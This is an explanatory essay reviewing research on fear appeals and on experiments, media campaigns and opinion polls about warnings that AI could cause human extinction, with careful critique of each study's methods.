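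*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, is the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, pooling 248 samples with 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one, a neutral one or none. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the more frightening message would be closer to what it recommended about 58 per cent of the time.

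Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had used stricter criteria, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior. They found six. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people to separate the effects of self-efficacy and response efficacy. Their analysis is not an independent check on the 2015 result, because most of the experiments are the same and Albarracín worked on both.

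| Meta-analysis | Outcomes | Average effect (d) | Effect by efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.29 | 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Peters, Ruiter and Kok, as reported by Bigsby and Albarracín | Behaviour | 0.11, which could be chance | 0.31 when efficacy was high |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Intentions and behaviour | 0.31 | 0.35 when the message said the response works, 0.18 when it didn't address this |

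All three studies found that fear appeals work better when they offer a remedy, but they disagree on whether threat has any effect without one. Peters, Ruiter and Kok concluded that threat changes behaviour only when efficacy is high. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a positive average effect even in the 154 samples whose messages had no efficacy statement, and found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

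Part of the difference comes from what they counted, because attitudes are easier to change than habits. Also, people who receive a message without an efficacy statement may already have plenty of efficacy, as smokers do when they know that giving up cigarettes protects their lungs. Many people in the 154 samples probably knew the remedy, so the result doesn't show that threat works on people who see no way to avoid the danger. Writing on the website Sciencer (2016), a researcher who co-wrote the 2013 analysis blames earlier reviews for including experiments that could not settle the question. He argues that a fair test of fear also has to raise people's confidence that they can remove the threat.

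However, Peters, Ruiter and Kok selected studies so strictly that they had very little evidence left, and the evidence that a warning without a remedy does harm is weaker than the evidence that it does less good. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found the most defensive reactions when strong fear was combined with low efficacy. But Bigsby and Albarracín found no significant backfire even from messages that called the remedy ineffective, though they had only 17 comparisons of such messages. The debate continues, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that public bodies take opposite sides.

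Individual fear appeals can also fail even when the average effect is positive. One of the 248 samples comes from an experiment by Witte and a colleague that stressed severity, susceptibility and the value of condoms, yet had an effect of −0.32. It had only 122 participants, so this may be chance. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes another failure, in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues promoted vaccination by showing people pictures of sick children, which strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

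Three other results bear on how to write a warning. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (−0.05) in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. This supports neither the idea that more fear is always better nor the idea that a lot of fear does harm. They also found that fear appeals worked better for one-time actions (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21). Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people they were capable of the response added nothing (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). This last result is tentative because only one experiment in their collection had varied that kind of statement separately.

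There is little evidence on whether fear appeals change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. It found that fear appeals made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

### Reminders of death

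Any warning about extinction reminds people that they will die. According to terror management theory, which three American psychologists developed in the 1980s, people manage their fear of death by valuing themselves and by belonging to something that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion. When something reminds them of death, they first try not to think about it and later hold more strongly to what they already believe. If the theory is right, a warning that AI could kill everyone might make a patriot more eager to win the AI race and a technology enthusiast more devoted to progress.

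The theory once seemed well supported. In a typical experiment from 1994, American students wrote about either their own death or a neutral subject, then judged one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic author more strongly. In 2010 Brian Burke and two colleagues pooled 277 experiments on the theory and found an average correlation of 0.35, which is large for social psychology.

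The replication record is much worse. Many Labs 4 (Richard Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 1994 experiment at 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the effect. Some laboratories used a procedure that the original researchers had helped design, but this made no difference. Supporters of the theory replied that the team had departed from its own plan for how many participants each laboratory needed. One failed replication doesn't refute all the other experiments, but if journals mostly published the successes, the average across 277 experiments would look large even if the effect were small or absent.

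Tannenbaum and colleagues tested terror management theory's predictions about fear appeals, since 89 of their 248 samples had messages that mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death will backfire when the message asks people to give up something that makes them feel good about themselves, such as a suntan. The average effects were in that direction (−0.11 with death mentioned, 0.48 without), but the second figure came from six samples and the difference could have been chance. The theory also predicts that messages mentioning death work better after a delay, but they did not clearly do so. Given these results, it would be unwise to rely on terror management theory when wording an AI warning or condemning one.

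### Doom messages about the climate

Climate change is a better comparison for AI than smoking is, because the danger is shared, people argue about it along political lines, and individuals can do little without governments. Frightening messages also seem to work less well for climate change. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect size of only 0.06 for environmental topics, the lowest of their ten categories, against 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for environmental and social topics, close to their overall average. Each of the two environmental figures comes from little more than ten samples, and neither category is limited to the climate.

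Campaigners most often cite *Fear Won't Do It*, which Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole published in 2009. In two British studies, they asked people how they responded to pictures and symbols of climate change. Dramatic and frightening images got people's attention and made the issue seem important, but tended to leave them feeling personally powerless. People engaged more with images connected to their everyday lives. In Witte's terms, the frightening pictures raised threat and lowered efficacy. However, the researchers recorded only what people said about the images and did not track what they did afterwards.

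In a study published in 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer came close to comparing warnings with and without a remedy. They gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended either in catastrophe or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after reading the catastrophic ending, and less sceptical after the hopeful one. The experiment was small and measured only beliefs.

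In the largest test so far, Madalina Vlasceanu and an international team compared 11 ways of encouraging people to respond to climate change. Their study, published in 2024, had 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One method, a gloomy account of climate change's effects, raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 per cent, more than any other method. The researchers also gave people a tedious task that earned real trees for planting. None of the methods increased the effort people put into it, and several, including the gloomy account, reduced it. The effects on belief and policy support were small and appeared mostly among people who were not already sceptical.

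Sharing has some value to a campaign that wants politicians to notice public concern. But someone who judges a frightening AI video by how often people share it may conclude that fear works, even if viewers are no more willing to do anything difficult.

### From personal health to human extinction

A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit whatever other people do, but writing to a legislator about superintelligence helps only if enough others write, the legislator responds, other countries agree to the same rules, and the rules work. Psychologists use the term collective efficacy for people's belief that they can achieve something by acting together. The meta-analyses offer little guidance on it, since four-fifths of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection were about health, and the remedy was usually something a person could do alone.

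This makes it harder to convince people that an action will work (response efficacy) than that they can take it (self-efficacy). Nearly everyone can sign a petition, and ControlAI's ready-made letters make taking part easier still and may well increase the number of letters sent. But the reader in the invented example who thought the letter was easy and the treaty hopeless still ended up at −7. If response efficacy matters most for AI too, campaigners should spend more of their time explaining why an agreement could work and who has achieved something similar.

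A frightening message about a collective danger can still ask for a simple personal act. The University of Waterloo lecture *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* distinguishes individual from collective danger and uses the "Daisy" television advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election. The advertisement showed a small girl counting petals, then a nuclear explosion, and asked people to vote for Lyndon Johnson. Fear appeals tend to work better when they ask for a one-time action, such as voting in an election. Johnson won by a landslide, but he was already far ahead, so his victory doesn't show that the advertisement worked.

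The finding that fear appeals have some effect without an efficacy statement is also one of the least likely to carry over to AI. Witte expects people to draw on their own experience when a warning leaves out the remedy. This works for smoking because most people know someone who has quit, but people have no experience of a government stopping a superintelligence.

James Dillard, who has studied warnings for 40 years, points out in *Communications researcher explains how fear in health messaging has gone wrong* (Dillard, 2022) that experiments usually compare a fear appeal with a weak message or none. Health officials in the COVID-19 pandemic, however, had to compete with politicians who called the virus a flu and with people who attacked the officials' motives. Dillard's own research suggests that fear has to rise and then fall for a message to work, and the remedy normally reduces the fear.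 In the case of AI, an eminent scientist can also reduce it by saying there is nothing to worry about.

Researchers can call a smoker defensive for rejecting the evidence on lung cancer, because that evidence is overwhelming. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, so someone who rejects the warning may be managing their fear or may simply find the sceptics more convincing. Researchers who counted all disagreement on a questionnaire as fear control would be assuming that the warnings are right.

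Witte's categories also need changing for AI in how they treat protest. In her example of people who live next to a nuclear reactor, she counts angry protest among the ways they control their fear. That makes sense if the right response is a private precaution, but PauseAI recommends protest, and anger at the AI companies may get people to turn up. Researchers have begun to test frightening and hopeful articles about AI, but to apply Witte's model they must first decide whether an angry reader is rejecting the message or acting on it.

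The experiments suggest that a warning is more persuasive when it comes with a credible remedy. Health campaigners can usually be both honest and encouraging, because giving up smoking does work. AI campaigners can't be sure that their remedy will work, and some people who accept their warnings become fatalistic. A speaker who privately thinks a treaty has little chance of success can't honestly present it as a credible remedy.

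## Experiments on messages about AI risk

A few researchers have tested fear appeals and other messages about AI itself. Most of their studies are small, and several come from people who want the public to worry more. Some studies compare a warning with no message, some compare it with a rival message, and others compare the same people's answers before and after the warning.

### Fear, hope and a mixture

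The closest thing to a test of Witte's model is a 2024 master's dissertation by a University of Oxford student, who summarised it on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Johanna. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and might cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused it or because it got out of control. One version dealt only with the risks (fear), another stressed promising efforts to reduce them (hope), and a third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group, the control, read no article. Everyone then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and answered questions about policy.

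The fear article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Nine per cent of those who read the fear article gave existential risk the top rating, "extremely high", against 2 per cent of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that was about 27 people in 300, against six. The share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

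The fear article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. People who reported feeling afraid were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI above the level in the control group. Average support for the agency was highest among people who read the hope article, but the differences between the three articles could easily have been due to chance. An automatically generated summary on the forum states that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation, which overstates the results.

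Johanna's analysis suggests why the hope article did as well as the fear article. Readers who felt more fear tended to support regulation more, but so did readers who believed regulation would work and readers who found the article credible. Readers found the fear article less credible. This is roughly what Witte would predict, since the hope article supplied the efficacy that the fear article lacked. But Johanna assigned only the articles at random. Someone who already trusted government might have rated regulation as effective and supported it whichever article they read, so the experiment can't show that believing regulation would work caused readers to support it.

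She also asked whether people intended to read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. Those who had read the fear or the hope article were somewhat more likely than the control group to say yes. The effects were small, and people can easily state an intention in a survey without acting on it.

The study's main weakness is that it used only one article for each emotion. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, pointed out that some other property of the articles could have produced the differences. Using several articles for each emotion would have helped separate the effect of fear from the effects of a particular text. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some of her findings are flukes. The effect on perceived risk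 is the most reliable of these findings because it appeared in all her measures of existential risk.

### Articles about ordinary risks and benefits

Three American researchers ran a larger experiment in May 2024, published in 2025, that had little to do with extinction. One group of 877 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on the harm AI might do to jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. Another 829 read a matching article on the benefits in the same areas, and 1,330 read only a short definition of AI.

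On seven-point scales, the risk article, which covered everyday harms, lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 of a point, while the benefits article raised it by 0.24. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21, and the benefits article did not reduce that support.

The risk article also slightly reduced people's faith in science as a way of solving problems. In a Dutch experiment with 658 participants, an alarmist article about AI and disinformation reduced readers' trust in journalism in general. Campaigners who warn about AI may not want either effect, because they depend heavily on eminent scientists and newspapers.

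In the American experiment, the researchers dropped anyone in the two article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the page, but the control group had no article to read, so impatient people remained only in that group. This flaw probably doesn't explain much of the results, because the same rule applied to both article groups and they moved in opposite directions. The articles also combined so many arguments that nobody can tell which ones worked.

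Much shorter messages have much smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a research note from 2021, tested single sentences in a national survey. Support for the development of AI was 58 per cent with no sentence, 59 per cent after a sentence about social progress, and 55 per cent after one warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Pictures of menacing film AIs made no difference. In 2023 the pollster YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support for the pause was 58 per cent with the plain version, 61 per cent with the supporters' argument included, and 60 per cent with arguments from both sides.

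Optimistic articles can also shift opinion. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found that an article framing AI as progress increased trust in it. In a second experiment, where people interacted with an AI system, the same framing increased trust indirectly, by reducing fear. The effects were modest, but people who hear warnings about AI also hear advertisements for it, and most experiments on warnings leave out these positive messages.

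### Before and after

Several researchers have measured the same people's views before and after a warning, which is cheaper than recruiting a control group. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory questioned 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten surveys of 50. Before and after seeing one news article or video about AI existential risk, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the chance that AI would cause it.

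The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. On average, 40 per cent of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, with a range of 26 to 64 per cent depending on the item. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did.

Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of this was persuasion. People who answer the same question about AI and extinction before and after watching a video on the subject can guess which answer the researcher is hoping for. The Observatory's 40 per cent also counts only the people who moved AI up their lists, and some would have done so even if answers had simply varied at random. The change in the average estimate is better evidence because it includes both rises and falls, which offset each other.

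An even simpler design is to ask people how much a text has changed their minds. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, did this in a pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts. One presented experts' opinions, one explained the tendency of AI systems to take goals literally, one used an analogy about superintelligence, and one told a story about gradually losing control. Afterwards 79 per cent reported more concern about catastrophic risk. The story did best on average and the explanation of literal goals did worst, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

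Wilson concludes that the pilot confirms a moderate effect on people's concern, citing an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f). That statistic measures how much responses to the four texts differed from one another, not how much reading any of them changed people's minds. The 79 per cent figure is accurate, but it comes from people who had just read a warning and were then asked whether it had warned them, and most people would probably say yes out of politeness.

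In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a more careful test published in June 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues examined whether describing AI as though it were a person, for example by saying that a system "thinks" or "decides", affects people's views of it. They gave 718 Americans reading packets on AI that either used or avoided such language, and found little or no difference in their views afterwards. To check that a single reading could change anybody's opinion at all, they gave a further group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Of the 100 people who read it, 97 passed a comprehension test and went into the analysis.

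After the Doomsday packet, people thought AI's effect on society was less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second. A Bayes factor is how many times better the answers fit a change than no change, so it measures the strength of the evidence for a change but is a poor guide to its size. The result was inconclusive for people's views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is central to the misalignment argument.

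Of the two positive results, the one on safety testing is weaker. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about AI's effect on society before and after people read the Doomsday packet, but they asked two different sets of questions about safety testing, always in the same order. The second set may have drawn more sceptical answers regardless of what people had read. Comparing two groups that answered the same questions would remove this problem. Hou and colleagues did this for anthropomorphic language, but they compared the Doomsday packet's readers only with their own earlier answers.

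Their main finding is that what a text claims about AI seems to matter more than whether its verbs make the system sound human, which should reassure speakers who worry about saying that an AI system "wants" something. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to explain social issues, has also tested definitions of AI. In the tests described in its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the two best definitions made people more likely to understand that AI finds patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as conscious. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute also recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm. However, it aims to build support for AI that reduces bias and serves the public, so the same advice may not help a campaign about extinction.

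### Newcomers and experts

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. These respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

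Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates how persuasive the event was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range.

Changes in people's estimates varied greatly with how much they said they already knew. Nine of the 15 who said they had known only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The most likely explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who were surprised by the talk may have concluded that they had known very little.

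The audience was unusually sympathetic from the start. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Half the audience did not complete both questionnaires. Kestin and Soares, who reported the results, disclose that Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the book. They acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to agree, though the answers were anonymous.

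Experts were just as hard to persuade in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly published machine learning researchers, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read one of four passages and rated the statements again. Stuart Russell's passage explained the alignment problem, Bill Joy's older one warned about technology in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vividly described the near future. The fourth, a magazine article on AI misuse that left out existential risk, served as a baseline.

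None of the passages clearly changed anyone's views. Readers' views drifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant complained about "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and two objected to forecasts that merely extended a line on a graph. Field concludes that experts tend to respond better to expert-backed arguments than to alarmist scenarios, though these differences were not statistically significant either.

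Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. A study this small could detect only a large effect. Also, 77 per cent of participants already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which left them little room to move further towards that view.

Field suspects that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and those who knew it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same correlation. Field tested the explanation more directly by giving sceptics limited exposure to the arguments, and this changed very little.

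### A contest between eighteen messages

The studies so far measure the effect of a single warning, but campaigners more often have to choose between several. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

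They used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). In each of 15 questions, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This prevents people from giving every message a high mark, as they often do when they rate messages one at a time.

Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 places to fill. With 18 messages, each person sees a given message about 3.3 times (60 ÷ 18). The simplest way to score a message is:

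score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose someone sees a message about jobs three times and picks it twice as the most compelling and never as the least. The message scores 2 ÷ 3, or about +0.67. If the same person sees a message about extinction four times and picks it once as the most compelling and twice as the least, it scores (1 − 2) ÷ 4, or −0.25. Averaging over everyone gives each message a score between −1 and +1, which determines its rank. A message that people choose equally often as most and least compelling scores zero.

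Each question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero. Some messages must therefore finish above zero and others below it, whether all 18 are persuasive or all are useless. Two hypothetical readers who privately rate the same four messages out of ten illustrate the problem.

| Message about | Reader A | Reader B | Answer both give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 9 | 4 | Most compelling |
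| Children | 8 | 3 | – |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 7 | 2 | – |
| Extinction | 6 | 1 | Least compelling |

MaxDiff measures which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changes a belief or gets anyone to act. Two readers who rank the messages the same way will give the same answers, even if one finds the extinction message fairly convincing and might well sign a petition after seeing it, while the other would ignore it.

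In the real test, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk averaging lowest. In their summary, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

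With only three messages per theme, one clumsy message can lower a theme's average considerably. For example, the mental health average rose to zero without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The existential risk messages may also have been poor examples. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that theme matters more than style, but a fair comparison of themes would need many more messages on each.

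The winning theme, jobs, also has a drawback, since people can find a warning about jobs compelling without doing anything to help a campaign to regulate AI. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected the danger with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which commissions research on how to mobilise the public over AI. Such organisations have an interest in finding a message they can recommend, but no obvious interest in playing down the risk of extinction. The researchers think that risk is real and say they were among the people moved to act by early warnings. They hope that public anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that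 also protect against catastrophe.

### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people don't respond to warnings of extinction. The first, that people avoid thinking about death, relies on terror management theory, which has a poor replication record. Their own results also count against it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about superintelligence, though they remind people of death at least as much. The children's theme succeeded partly because of stories about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

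The second reason is exponential growth bias, a tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. If a quantity doubles every four months, it will be 512 times as large after three years. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every four months will predict that it becomes only ten times as large. People who think this way may find *AI 2027* far-fetched, because in it AI systems speed up the research that improves them. The bias might also help explain why some people in Rethink Priorities' survey dismissed extinction because AI is "not a threat yet". It is less obvious why it should affect how people respond to a single sentence about extinction that doesn't require them to extrapolate.

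The third is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues add the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In August 2025 newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and a lawsuit over his death. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Searches about regulation had not risen like this after the 2023 statement on extinction.

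The searches are one of the few signs of what people do outside a survey, but Trippenbach and colleagues warn that they are volatile and a poor guide to lasting political interest. People may search out of curiosity or grief instead.

Nuclear war is an obvious objection to the third explanation. In 1983 few Americans had experienced a nuclear attack, yet the television film *The Day After*, which showed one, affected public opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but they fitted the explanation to a case whose outcome they already knew. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three mechanisms applies to AI. A fairly easy test would be to give people the same warning about extinction with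 or without a passage about their own town or family, and see whether the personal version did better.

### How fear can work when extinction comes last

Johanna's results and the MaxDiff results conflict less than they appear to, mostly because the studies made different comparisons. Johanna's results seem to favour frightening messages about existential risk, while the MaxDiff results seem to favour not mentioning it.

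| Study | People | What the warning was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna | 1,200 | A control group, and articles with a different tone |
| Risk and benefit articles, May 2024 | 3,036 | A control group, and good news about AI |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 | The same people's earlier answers |
| Wilson | 100 | Other warnings; readers judged their own change |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | 97 | The same people's earlier answers |
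| Kestin and Soares | 89 | The same people's earlier answers |
| Field | 87 | The same people's earlier answers, and a baseline article |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Seventeen other messages |

Suppose 10 per cent of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, 14 per cent after a warning about extinction and 18 per cent after a warning about jobs. An experiment comparing the extinction warning with no message would show that the warning leads more people to sign. A MaxDiff test would rank it below the jobs warning. Both results would be correct, and a campaigner who could use only one message would have a reason to choose the jobs warning.

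The two studies also varied different things. Johanna's articles were all about AI catastrophe and differed in tone, while Trippenbach and colleagues changed the subject. They also varied the style of some messages, and the versions of the jobs and children messages that stressed a risk did especially well. Their study suggests that people would rather hear about a threat to their job or their children than about one to humanity, and it gives no reason to think that frightening people fails.

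The messages also differed in length. Johanna's participants read an article explaining how a catastrophe might happen, while people in the MaxDiff test saw only a short message. "AI could take your job" needs no explanation, but the claim that AI could end humanity is easy to dismiss without the intermediate steps. If that is the main reason extinction came last, it is a bad subject for a poster but may work well in a documentary, which has time to explain those steps.

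The best choice of warning also depends on what people are asked to sign. The MaxDiff question was about taking action in general. A warning about jobs might get more signatures than a warning about extinction for a retraining scheme or a tax on automation. It may not get more for the worldwide halt to superintelligence development that MIRI proposes, because a halt makes little sense to anyone who has heard only about jobs.

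The studies broadly agree on several points. Members of the public usually report more concern immediately after spending a few minutes with a warning about AI. In the two studies that reported average estimates of the likelihood of extinction or a comparable disaster, the estimates rose by six or seven percentage points, from 13.5 per cent in one and about 50 per cent in the other. Support for regulation rises after people read quite different kinds of article, including hopeful ones. People who already know the subject hardly change their views, though the samples of experts are too small to be sure. Hoes and Gilardi, who used headlines to test the distraction hypothesis, also found that a brief warning can raise concern about catastrophe.

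All the studies in the table recorded answers in a single sitting or at a single event. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it did not follow up with its own participants. None of the studies measured behaviour either. This is a serious gap because in the 63-country climate experiment, the gloomy message increased sharing but reduced effort.

A trial that measured behaviour would have to be large. Suppose 2 per cent of people write to a legislator without seeing any message, and a warning doubles that to 4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need more than 1,100 people in each group. Comparing warnings about jobs, children and extinction with a control group would take about 4,500 people, and more if each warning came in several versions. The researchers would also have to count the letters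 actually sent and contact people again some weeks later to see whether the effect lasted.

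## How warnings reach the public and what polls show

In an experiment, researchers show people a warning and ask what they think a few minutes later. In ordinary life, people have to come across the warning, usually among other news, and they also hear from politicians who dismiss it. Opinion polls measure what people believe after all of this, but they can't easily show which message led to those beliefs.

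### Letters, paid videos and a film

Most people who know about the open letters of 2023 and 2026 probably heard of them from journalists. News coverage is free for campaigners and reaches a large audience, but editors write the headlines and drop the story within days. Online video gives campaigners more control and more time to explain the argument, if they can find presenters whom people already like to watch.

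Some groups now train such presenters. MeteoWeb (2026), an Italian website, summarises a Washington Post report on an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, for online creators who normally cover romance novels, climate change or gadgets. The organisers want them to explain to a non-technical audience why a misaligned superintelligence could be lethal. Campaigners have also used sponsored posts and worked with Hank Green, who makes popular science videos. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, has appeared in viral videos with Senator Bernie Sanders and in *The AI Doc*, a documentary that MeteoWeb credits with millions of views. Campaigners hope worried viewers will put pressure on legislators.

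Campaign-funded videos reach people whom the letters and books miss, since those who follow someone for book recommendations are unlikely to visit MIRI's website. The videos also rely on the audience's trust in the presenter, which may suffer if viewers learn about the funding.

View counts are a poor measure of success because they include people who left after a few seconds and people who already agreed. If a sponsor pays $20,000 for a video that gets a million views, each view costs two cents. If one viewer in 200 becomes more worried and stays that way, the sponsor has paid $4 for each of those viewers. A campaign needs the second figure, which depends on how long a warning's effect lasts, and the experiments on AI messages have not measured that.

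### Two insiders and a president

Employees who speak out can get free worldwide coverage. In the best-known case, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reports that he was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

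The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon, though a company would normally play down a resignation like this. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

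CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios covered the story. On 12 September Vox ran an article headlined "The week the AI freakout went mainstream", and Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened". The same day, Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to pace the development of more capable systems. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

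On 11 September, President Trump was asked about extinction from AI. He said he had no such concerns and was worried about failing to win at AI. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things "that won't happen", and soon afterwards he was calling the fear of extinction a hoax.

Much of the public noticed at least part of this. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, completed on 20 September, in which 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but probably no documentary or sponsored video has reached nearly that share of the country in two weeks.

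### How the answer scale changes the headline

In four American polls between October 2025 and October 2026, pollsters asked whether AI might end humanity, and the headline figures ranged from 33 to 73 per cent.

YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October 2025. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers a poll the network ran with the Washington Post and Ipsos. The Pulse of NH, which carries the same story, gives the dates as 9 to 13 October and the sample as 2,545 adults.

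| Poll | Answers counted in the headline | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo | "Somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% |
| Public First for Politico | At least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "Somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
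| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | "High risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |

Wording explains much more of the 40-point spread than sampling error does, since the Yahoo, Politico and ABC polls have margins of error of only two or three points. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, as most parents are about kidnapping. Quinnipiac asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. "Moderate risk" is also vague. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, could reasonably call that moderate.

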